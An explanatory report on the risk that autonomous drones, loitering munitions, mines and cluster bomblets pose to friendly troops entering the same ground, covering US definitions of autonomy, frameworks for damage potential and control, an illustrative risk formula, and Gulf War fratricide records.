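# Autonomous weapons on ground that friendly troops will enter: fratricide, capture by the enemy and loss of control

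## The situation and the weapons involved

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies want such weapons especially for ground where the enemy jams radio links, because a weapon that needs no operator keeps working there. Often the army also plans to take that ground, so its soldiers may enter while the weapons are still searching for targets, and the weapons may attack them. When an army's weapons kill or wound its own or allied troops, this is called fratricide, or friendly fire.

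In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a combat test that comes close to this situation. New Scientist published his account from a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, and Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, relays the details. About two years earlier, during counteroffensive operations near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, ten quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out in an assigned stretch of the front. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Afterwards piloted drones flew out to see what the ten had hit.

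Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers and one truck". According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he was not present at the test, which one of the Ukrainian military units ran. No recording of the attack exists. The piloted drones could find bodies and a wrecked truck, but inspecting the site afterwards cannot show what the software recognised or why it attacked one object and not another.

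The evidence for the killings is a second-hand account from one man, who sells drones. A report by the German broadcaster ntv, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), presents them as the manufacturer's assertion. Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed any of this and is unlikely to, because officially Ukraine fields no system that selects and attacks targets without a person. He adds that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feed, so the feature that makes the claim important also makes it hard to check. In an article that Salon republished, Amy McAuliffe, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, notes reports that the drones flew a preprogrammed mission, which leaves open whether they selected their targets at all.

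Kokhanovskyy's account is still the nearest thing to a public example, and the problem it raises would remain even if some details were wrong. He said of the drones' mode that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead". That description includes no exception for Ukrainian troops. A counteroffensive puts infantry on ground that the enemy holds, and if a Ukrainian squad had reached the assigned stretch while the drones were still searching it, nobody could have seen what was happening or called the drones off.

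American politicians have begun to ask what happens when soldiers reach ground where their own side's weapons are still live, that is, armed and able to attack. In a letter of June 2026, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon's revised rules would prevent friendly fire on American troops by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also raised the possibility that a foreign adversary might deliberately cause such incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded in haste.

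### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Engaging a target means attacking it. A supervised autonomous weapon also attacks on its own, but a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department still counts it as autonomous because it attacks if the person does nothing.

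A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find candidates, track and rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch, but the operator must choose the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent after the five tanks on a certain ridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent after any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous.

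Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile itself need not have any mechanism to enforce this. If a friendly vehicle drives into view in the meantime, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous and may hit that vehicle.

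The department calls such a hit an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term covers fratricide and the killing of civilians, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit.

The directive defines "failure" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The term covers malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a weapon false signals, such as a false satellite position) and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If a squad arrives an hour early, that is an unanticipated situation, and a weapon that attacks the squad has failed even if every component worked and the software ran as written. The department wants the probability and consequences of failure reduced to "acceptable levels". It states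 that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a military could achieve by not attacking at all.

These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing terms and describes a debate in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

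### What it takes to keep control

Classifying weapons by who selects the target does not settle whether the person who launched a weapon still controls it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides control over an unwatched machine into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the machine will behave where it will operate, including the conditions under which it will fail, and so use it only where it will behave properly. The operator must also be able to correct the machine when it does not behave properly.

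Loss of control means that a weapon no longer acts as its operators intend and they cannot correct it in time. The causes Scharre lists are mostly mundane (malfunctions, software bugs, a changed environment and human error), but they also include hacking.

How quickly a person can correct a weapon depends on the kind of control. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval, so the operator can check what it did before it goes on. A supervised system carries on unless someone halts it, usually after a delay, because the signal takes time to travel or the person needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Nobody can monitor a fully autonomous system and intervene in time. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat whose owner is away and learns whether it worked only after coming home. The Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut also learned the outcome afterwards,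 by sending piloted drones.

The test also shows that being able to predict what a weapon will do is not enough to protect friendly troops. On Kokhanovskyy's account, the operators could predict their drones rather well, since the drones would attack anything the software recognised in the area. That was a reason for confidence while only Russians were there, but if Ukrainian infantry had walked in, the operators could have predicted just as accurately that the drones would attack them. Without a link, the operators also had no way to correct the drones. They could only have kept troops out of the area until the drones were spent, which requires knowing when that is and being able to reach every unit that might advance.

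Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do when it fails, before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the weapon's task and surroundings as well as on how long the failure lasts. An autonomous car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. By the same reasoning, a drone over an empty treeline becomes more dangerous to its owners when their platoon moves into the trees, even if the drone itself hasn't changed.

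### How the weapons stay in an area

The risk to soldiers about to cross the ground depends a good deal on how a weapon stays there and what ends its active life, the time when it is armed and able to attack.

A loitering munition is a single-use flying weapon that circles or searches an area before diving onto a target. Its search ends when it strikes or when its battery or fuel runs out, but a warhead that lands without exploding is still a hazard to anyone who finds it. The ten Bakhmut quadcopters seem to have been loitering munitions, since Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they "slammed into a field".

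Reusable armed drones and ground robots carry a gun, bombs or missiles and can attack more than once, so one wrong identification may be followed by another. In Scharre's most extreme case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, potentially over a wide area. A reusable drone also has to come back, so advancing troops may meet it on its return flight as well as over the enemy's positions. A ground robot doesn't need energy to stay in the air, so it can hold a position for as long as its batteries power the sensors and the gun. This makes it harder to tell from outside whether a motionless robot is still active.

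Munitions that wait on the ground are the oldest of these weapons. A simple mine goes off no matter who triggers it. A more complex munition could use sensors and software to check whether a passing object is a tank before it fires. Either may stay dangerous long after the unit that laid it has moved on, and neither gives the warning that a rotor or an engine would. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not apply to mines. Whether it covers a munition that lands, lies in wait and selects its own target may therefore depend on whether someone classifies that munition as a mine.

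The groups overlap in practice. A quadcopter is a flying weapon, but it becomes a waiting one if it lands beside a road and keeps its camera running for a few hours. Soldiers therefore cannot tell from a drone's model alone how long it will threaten them.

### What is in use in 2026

Drones of all kinds account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of those drones are not autonomous in the sense above. Reliable numbers do not exist, but McAuliffe, in Salon, judges that drones with AI functions for recognising targets, navigating or steering are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed.

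Drones with AI on board mostly use it late in the flight. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone struck a probable Russian tank after losing the link to its operator, who had already selected the tank; the software only finished the approach. One Ukrainian guidance module tracks a target over the last 500 metres. Russia has fitted some of its Iranian-derived Geran attack drones with seekers that steer the final phase after a person has selected the target. All of these are semi-autonomous under the American definition. They can also endanger friendly troops, because the operator cannot change the choice of target once the link fails.

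Claims of full autonomy are fewer. Analysts in Ukraine who have studied wreckage of Russia's V2U drone believe it can select its own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that his country had struck Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. This seems to conflict with the Ukrainian defence ministry's own ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An older, often-cited case is the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter, which a 2021 UN report said may have operated autonomously in Libya. Glavcom notes that nobody confirmed any deaths from it.

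On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public evidence that the Pentagon runs any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems, like those behind well-known chatbots) inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, which makes one of those models, refused to allow that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called frontier models "simply not reliable enough" for it. The drones found in Ukraine use narrower image-recognition software that runs on a small onboard computer.

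One strike with such a computer is much better documented than the Bakhmut test. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times investigated, and Digital Trends relays its findings. People had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. Onboard software then chose what to attack there, most likely propane tanks, but the drone never reached its target. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to running AI programs. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code on it was unencrypted and still readable. Ukrainian officials said the code revealed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that forensic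 analysis found no link to an operator, and that the drone failed to clear a building and blew up near people sheltering.

The physical evidence establishes what the drone carried, what its software looked for and that nobody could abort, all of which the Bakhmut story leaves open. The three civilians died because the drone hit something on the way. The evidence does not show that the software mistook a person for a fuel tank.

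Even with the code available, the strike is hard to classify. If the gas station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where on it to hit, much as a homing missile does. If the station was the area to search, the software selected the target, and the weapon was autonomous. McAuliffe calls it a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", while Digital Trends treats it as a case in which no human made the final selection. The difference affects the risk to friendly soldiers nearby, because a drone that can attack only one chosen structure endangers anyone close to that structure or under the flight path, while one that searches an area for a class of objects may also attack a friendly fuel truck that has just pulled in.

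## How the danger depends on time, area and the number of live weapons

If a drone's software mistakes a friendly fuel truck for an enemy one, the harm is limited when the drone has one small charge and five minutes of battery left, but far worse with a weapon that carries ten missiles and searches until evening. Scharre splits this potential for damage into five parts: the inherent hazard, the delay before correction, the speed of attack, the ammunition carried and the weapon's reach.

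Inherent hazard is the harm that results when a weapon does its task wrongly. It depends on how heavily the weapon is armed and what it attacks. Scharre contrasts an autonomous weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs with one armed with a taser, and notes that a weapon built to attack people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Similarly, a weapon that searches only for tanks is less dangerous to friendly infantry entering the area on foot, but it still endangers friendly tanks.

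The number of wrong attacks a weapon can make before someone stops it depends on how fast it attacks and how long correction takes. Suppose a gun can fire at a new target every two seconds, and its supervisor needs twenty seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. The gun could make about ten wrong attacks even though a person was supervising it throughout. Scharre makes a similar point about a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control".

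A long delay can result from enemy jamming or from a commander's decision, made before anything has gone wrong, to give up contact with the weapon. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) points out that a commander may prefer radio silence, for instance to surprise the enemy, even if it means that nobody can monitor the weapon and shut it down.

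A weapon's ammunition limits the damage it can do, because once it runs out, a longer delay in stopping the weapon adds no further damage. The area the weapon can reach determines how many friendly units an error can affect. In Scharre's example, an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs and a quadcopter with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage over a much larger area.

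He also wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at the same time, since identical copies probably share any software flaw. Several hundred quadcopters with small charges can do a great deal of damage over the same sector, even though each can do little alone.

### The same error in four anti-radar weapons

To separate these effects, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that they all have the same seeker and the same targeting software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

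The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) flies for about four and a half minutes. Its seeker covers a narrow field, so the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful. HARM is semi-autonomous because a person picks the radar. A targeting error does harm only if a friendly object is in the seeker's field during the short time the seeker is on. Even then, the missile can hit only one wrong target, and the crew can stop firing more missiles.

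The Harpy is a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI's *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Scharre says it can fly for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long as HARM. Newer versions fly longer. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine hours for the Harpy NG, and Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* gives the same figure for current missions.

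A Harpy flies to an area its operators have set in advance and switches on its seeker to search for targets. If it does not find its highest-priority type of radar, it moves on to secondary targets. The search can last hours and cover a much larger area, so the weapon has more chances to encounter a friendly object and attack it because of the same software error. Each Harpy can still hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. Its operators can decide not to launch another, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

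The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that would fire missiles and return to base. One is semi-autonomous and searches as widely as a Harpy, but when it finds a radar it sends the target data, perhaps with an image, to a controller and waits for approval. If the controller mistakenly approves an attack on a friendly radar, the drone fires one missile at it. The controller can refuse further attacks once the mistake is apparent.

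The fully autonomous version of the drone attacks without waiting for human approval. It might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles, and the same error could lead it to attack one friendly object after another until it ran out of missiles. A sensor fault that would make a Harpy destroy at most one friendly radar could make this drone destroy several, even with an identical seeker and software.

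Scharre's comparison assumes an error, so it explains how far the consequences can spread but not how often such errors occur. It also assumes that the controller of the semi-autonomous drone has enough information to judge each target. A controller who approves whatever appears on the screen provides much less protection.

A HARM crew can assess one radar and what stands around it, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in a wide area is acceptable. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a task like the Harpy crew's for the operator of the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. Before launch, the operator has to assess whether the missile might hit friendly forces or civilians in that area, and program the missile accordingly.

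The operator's assessment of where friendly units are has little time to go out of date when a missile arrives within minutes. If the weapon searches for nine hours, the operator must predict where every friendly unit will be nine hours later, including units whose orders may change in the meantime.

### A rough estimate for arriving troops

*Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016) defines risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. A commander about to send soldiers onto ground where autonomous weapons may still be live needs a more detailed definition. The formula below is an illustration made for this report, not an established military method, and its numbers are invented.

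**Expected harmful attacks = N × s × e × q × k**

- N is the number of weapons the army launched.
- s is the share of them still live when the troops enter.
- e is the chance that a live weapon encounters the troops.
- q is the chance that a weapon which encounters them takes them for the enemy and attacks.
- k is the chance that such an attack causes casualties.

Suppose the army launches 100 weapons and a fifth of them are still live when the troops arrive (s = 0.20). If each of those 20 weapons has an even chance of encountering the troops (e = 0.5), about 10 will. With q = 0.05, those 10 encounters lead to an average of 0.5 attacks, and with k = 0.4, an average of 0.2 attacks cause casualties. Over many entries under the same conditions, the army would suffer about one such attack for every five entries.

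The commander could instead wait until only two of the weapons are live (s = 0.02). The enemy could make the weapons mistake friendly troops for enemies most of the time (q = 0.8).

| Situation | s | q | Expected harmful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops enter early | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Troops wait | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Troops enter early, enemy interferes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Troops wait, enemy interferes | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

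Waiting cuts the expected harm to a tenth, whether or not the enemy interferes. Interference raises it sixteenfold, so troops who wait and then face interference are in more danger than troops who enter early against an enemy who does not interfere.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the result is zero if any term is zero. If no weapon is live when the soldiers arrive, it doesn't matter how badly the software identifies them or what the enemy has done to it. An army can try to reduce s to zero with timers and similar limits, but it has no comparable way to reduce q to zero, since that would require software that never makes this mistake under any conditions.

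### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows each weapon one encounter and one attack. A drone that circles for hours may pass the same platoon many times. If it has an independent 5% chance of misidentifying the soldiers on each of ten passes, the chance that it does so at least once is about 40%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.4 raises the first result in the table from 0.2 to 1.6. But the passes may not be independent, because if the light and the soldiers' equipment stay the same, the software may classify the soldiers the same way every time. For a reusable drone or a ground robot, the estimate would also have to include the number of attacks each weapon can make.

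A single value for e does not show the effects of time and area. Soldiers who cross a field in ten minutes are less likely to encounter a weapon than soldiers who dig in there for the night, although some of the weapons will run out of power overnight. If the army spreads the same 100 weapons over four times as much ground, each weapon is less likely to find a particular platoon. But more platoons may be within the weapons' reach, and the army has to warn all of them.

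The average number of harmful attacks per entry also gives little information about how those attacks are distributed. If the weapons err independently, an average of 0.2 means that roughly 18% of entries involve at least one harmful attack. A shared software flaw could produce the same average with about four harmful attacks in one entry out of twenty and none in the others. A brigade might be able to absorb an occasional single loss, but four at once from its own weapons might stop its advance.

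*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a broader framework from the assessment of climate risk. It has four elements: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A weapon's range and how long it operates add to the hazard. Ground troops near the weapons who do not control them count as exposed, and poor training or unfamiliarity with the weapons makes them more vulnerable. Response includes limits on operating time, boundaries the weapon may not cross and remote deactivation.

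The formula leaves out what happens after the first attack, when soldiers may take cover and radio a warning, and an operator who still has a link may shut the other weapons down. It also treats its inputs as independent, whereas Blanchard and colleagues stress that sources of risk can compound each other. For example, jamming could block a shutdown order, which keeps s high, and also block the signal that identifies soldiers as friendly, which raises q.

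The formula also leaves out that the weapons may kill enemies who would otherwise have shot at the advancing troops, and that waiting may give the enemy time to bring up reinforcements. Its result alone is therefore not enough to justify sending the weapons, or to show that fewer people would die in an attack without them.

### Which numbers an army could know

An army can count N if its units record every launch, and it can estimate k by testing warheads against vehicles and dummies. Endurance tests can show how s falls over time, for example by measuring what share of a drone model's batteries are flat after forty minutes in the cold. Those tests cannot show whether a particular drone that has been silent since launch has crashed or has landed with its camera still running.

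Exercises and simulations can give a value for e, but that value holds only if the troops follow the planned route at the planned time.

The hardest input to measure is q. An army can walk its own soldiers past the weapon in trials and count the errors. If the software makes none in 60 independent trials, the army can be about 95% confident that q is below 0.05 under those conditions. To establish an error rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 error-free trials. UNIDIR cautions that observing a machine-learning system in a range of scenarios falls far short of formally verifying how it will behave. The enemy will also look for conditions that the trials did not cover, and so can change q after testing.

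Even a very low error rate may lead to many cases of fratricide if a weapon encounters friendly forces often enough. Scharre supposes that tests have verified a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter, which a policymaker might reasonably consider safe. The US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put the possible encounters between the Patriot air-defence system and friendly forces in the "millions". At that error rate, two million encounters would mean 200 cases of fratricide.

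People within an organisation also disagree about small probabilities. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 (working engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (management). Scharre notes that NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

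Blanchard and colleagues propose that assessors judge both each probability and the strength of the evidence for it. By that standard, a commander has more reason to rely on a well-tested limit on how long a weapon stays active than on a low value of q from trials in which nobody tried to deceive the software.

### Ground that nobody dares to enter

A weapon can deny its owners the use of ground without firing at them. Scharre writes that a weapon that behaves wrongly and no longer responds to commands could, like a "mad guard dog", seriously complicate operations by its presence alone. He credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with the point that an army could in this way produce "accidental mining", and would have to treat the area as if it had laid a minefield there.

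Suppose 99 of the 100 weapons in the example have confirmed that they are spent and the last has gone silent. If the silent weapon is live and the other inputs are unchanged, the formula gives an expected 0.01 harmful attacks. A commander in a desperate fight might accept that risk. But the figure depends on a value of q that may no longer apply, since whatever cut the link may also have damaged the weapon's sensors or software. The commander may therefore hold the troops back, send them around the area or take time to search for the missing weapon. If the troops stay out, the weapon causes no casualties, but the army cannot use the ground it meant to take.

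UNIDIR mentions a related possibility, in which machines pursue goals nobody gave them, such as denying an area "to friendlies as well as hostiles". Accidental mining can occur without such goals when a weapon has a broken radio and a charged battery.

Concern about control has influenced what armed forces buy. American, British and German programmes to build fully autonomous loitering weapons all ended before the weapons entered service. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this partly to technical problems and cost, and partly to controversy over autonomous targeting. They add that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

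Accidental mining differs from ordinary mining in how much ground it endangers and for how long. The unit that lays a minefield can mark its edges on a map, but a drone that has stopped responding may be anywhere within its remaining range, so troops waiting to advance may have to avoid a much larger area than the one the army assigned to the drone. However, a drone in the air will come down within hours, while a buried mine needs no battery to stay dangerous.

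## What mines and unexploded bomblets did to the armies that used them

Long before they had autonomous drones, armies left live weapons on ground they later crossed. In the Gulf War of 1991, one of the best-documented cases, American forces scattered mines and cluster bomblets over Kuwait and Iraq and then drove through some of the same areas. A scatterable mine comes from an aircraft or an artillery shell and usually lies on the surface until something triggers it or its timer runs out. Cluster bomblets, or submunitions, are small charges that a bomb, shell or rocket releases over a target, often by the hundred. A bomblet that fails to explode when it lands is called a dud, and it may still explode when somebody disturbs it.

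Much of what is known comes from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The military services told GAO they had used 117,634 mines, all with self-destruct timers. Of these, 116,770 were Gators, a mix of antitank and antipersonnel mines that aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The Marine Corps fired the other 864 from artillery. The Army reported no confirmed use but was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type.

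Aircraft dropped Gator mines along the flanks of American units, on an airbase in Kuwait to deny it to the Iraqis, and around bridges and culverts where Iraqi crews might hide Scud missile launchers. The services gave GAO no evidence that any of these mines had killed an Iraqi soldier, destroyed a vehicle or restricted enemy movement. Nobody can show what the army gained in return for the risk to its own troops, though the mines may have deterred Iraqi units without anyone recording it.

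### American casualties from mines and duds

The services recorded 1,364 American casualties in the war, counting both dead and injured. The table shows the causes that matter most here.

| Recorded cause | Killed | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy ground fire and Scud missiles | 53 | 234 | 287 |
| Land mines, Iraqi or unidentified | 12 | 69 | 81 |
| Unexploded US cluster bomblets | 22 | 58 | 80 |
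| Other unexploded munitions, unidentified | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Friendly fire | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| Unknown | 1 | 43 | 44 |

By these figures, leftover American bomblets killed more American soldiers than friendly fire in the usual sense did. All 80 bomblet casualties were in the Army, whose soldiers made up about three-quarters of all American casualties.

The services attributed none of the 81 mine casualties to American mines. They attributed 35 to Iraqi mines and could not identify the mine in the other 46 cases. GAO concluded that American mines might have caused some of 142 casualties, which matches the total of those 46, the 80 from bomblets and the 16 from unidentified munitions. The records are too inconsistent to establish whether they did. One document describes a soldier setting off a mine by hitting a tripwire, while another records that the same soldier stepped on an Iraqi cluster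 bomb.

The Defense Department objected that there was no evidence that American mines caused any of these casualties, and that other munitions could just as easily have caused some of those blamed on mines. Both points are fair, so the only confirmed harm from the army's own leftover weapons is from bomblets, and the harm from its own mines is unknown.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) gives an earlier and slightly higher count of at least 25 American personnel killed by American submunitions. It reports that the Army attributed 16 of those deaths to inappropriate handling. In one medical company, at least 11 members collected bomblets as souvenirs after an officer told some of them that the objects were harmless. Two died and seven were injured.

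The later report gives less support to the idea that careless soldiers were the main problem. Of the 177 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded munitions, it classes only 16 as casualties of unauthorised handling. Another 64 were carrying out assigned duties, and the circumstances of the remaining 97 are unknown. The two counts may differ partly because of how they classified cases such as the seven Army engineers who died while clearing bomblets from an Iraqi airfield. The engineers were handling the bomblets under orders, but the Defense Department blamed incorrect or incomplete training.

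### Why so many bomblets failed

A small mechanical fault in the M77 bomblet, which the Army fired from its Multiple Launch Rocket System, could leave a large area dangerous. A ribbon had to shake an arming screw loose while the bomblet tumbled during the first second or so after release. The bomblet then began to rotate in a direction that could tighten the screw again. Test personnel concluded that about half of the duds they analysed had failed because the screw was not fully loose. About a fifth had hit the surface at the wrong angle.

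A full launcher load of twelve rockets carried 7,728 M77 bomblets. In the Army's acceptance tests the dud rate ranged from 2% to 23%, so one load could leave anywhere from 154 to 1,777 duds. The highest rate came from rockets that testers had cooled to −25°F (about −32°C), far colder than Kuwait. But over half of the production lots in the inventory exceeded the Army's goal of 5%, and a Defense Department document put the M77's wartime rate at 10% to 20%.

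The Army did not start investigating the high dud rate until December 1989, after five years in which half the lots had missed the goal. Army officials told GAO that the designers had expected the rockets to be used against a Soviet attack in Europe, where American troops would probably have been on the defensive and would not have needed to occupy the ground the rockets hit. In 1991 the Army was attacking, so its soldiers had to cross such ground. The Army still defended its use of the rockets as reasonable, because they destroyed targets quickly and so may have reduced combat deaths, but one of its managers acknowledged that failing to consider the duds had increased the danger to friendly troops.

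### How a mine switches itself off

Scatterable mines pose a different problem from bomblets because they are supposed to stay dangerous for a time and then become inactive. An Army field manual quoted by GAO describes this sequence.

1. At launch the mine receives two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock.
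2. A short countdown gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or other dispenser time to leave.
3. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% fail this test and blow up at once.
4. The mine is now live, and stays live until a target sets it off or its time runs out. Crews usually choose 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.
5. The mine blows itself up when between 80% and 100% of that time has passed. A four-hour mine may therefore explode from 3 hours and 12 minutes onwards.

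If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the mine still stops working when its battery runs flat, within 120 days. This backup, called self-deactivation, is hard to defeat because it requires no moving part or correct command, but it is far too slow to help a unit that wants to cross the same week. It also leaves the explosive in place.

International rules now require both features in some mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, bans antipersonnel mines delivered from a distance unless they meet the standards in its technical annex. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Antitank mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a deactivation backup, only "to the extent feasible".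 The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

These limits do little to protect advancing soldiers. If an army scatters 1,000 antipersonnel mines with a 30-day timer, the limits allow all 1,000 to be live when its own troops arrive on day 2, and 100 to be live on day 31.

### Claimed and observed failure rates

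The Defense Department claimed that 99.99% of its mines self-destruct as intended, far above the protocol's standard. It based the figure on tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years at a proving ground, which left no live mines behind. But the Army's field manual stated that 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, at least 200 times the department's failure rate.

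Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that Kuwait paid to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed. At the official failure rate, about 12 of the mines used in the whole war should have failed to self-destruct.

The CMS count is seriously flawed because it includes 746 RAAMs, an artillery-fired antitank mine, although the services reported firing only 432. The Defense Department took this as a sign that the contractor had misidentified munitions. The services may instead have used more mines than they recorded, a possibility that some of the department's own experts raised. The conclusion does not depend on RAAMs, however. Without any artillery-fired mines, the count still includes 1,046 Gators in a single sector, or about 0.9% of all the Gators dropped. If the official rate is right, the contractor must also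 have misidentified nearly all of these.

There are other reasons to take the count seriously. Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company had no incentive to inflate the number of mines. The Defense Department's own project manager for mines visited the operation and judged its recording thorough and accurate. The department criticised the figures but gave GAO no others.

Not every mine called a dud can still explode. In a later test of another American system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, including 24 duds that had never armed and only one mine that could still explode. CMS treated every mine it found as hazardous, which was sensible for disposal, but its total is not a count of mines that would have exploded under a passing soldier. A flat battery does not guarantee safety either. CMS staff reported that what they thought were Gators exploded more than a year after the war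 with no apparent trigger, and guessed that the desert heat was responsible.

Much of the difference between the proving ground and Kuwait probably comes from the ground the mines landed on. Army manuals warn that self-destruct mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. Marines in the Gulf found that blowing sand buried mines lying on the surface and uncovered buried ones. The clean result from 67,000 mines is strong evidence of how they perform in the conditions at the test site, but little evidence of how they perform on dunes.

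The lack of confirmed casualties from American mines doesn't prove that the mines were safe. In the CMS sector, bomblet duds outnumbered mine duds by about 60 to 1. If that ratio held across the battlefield and each dud were equally dangerous, we would expect one or two casualties from mines alongside the 80 from bomblets. The records are poor enough that those one or two could easily be among the 46 casualties from unidentified mines.

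### Minefields that nobody recorded

A self-destruct timer protects friendly troops only if they know when it will run out and stay away until then. A Gator mine set to self-destruct after 48 hours can work perfectly and still kill a soldier who walks into it after 20. Poor records were therefore as dangerous as faulty fuzes, because they exposed troops to the mines that worked as well as to the ones that failed.

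According to an Army after-action report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later manoeuvred in minefields they had not known about. Another document stated that neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where the Gator minefields were or how long they would last. The joint procedures for passing on this information were out of date, and few people had received them. A Defense Department fact sheet described the warnings as "next to impossible to obtain and pass to ground component commanders".

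Bomblets were even harder to keep track of. Doctrine required units to report minefields but did not always require them to report or mark areas full of duds, because those were unintentional. Boundaries between units made this worse. A battalion of the 101st Airborne Division moved through an area where a different corps had fired cluster munitions, and one of its soldiers was injured stepping on a bomblet.

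A good record also helps when the fuzes fail. Troops who know where the mines fell can go around them, or wait and send a clearance team. Disposal experts dealing with Gators wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus half as much again, so they need to know when the mines landed.

### What the ground forces lost

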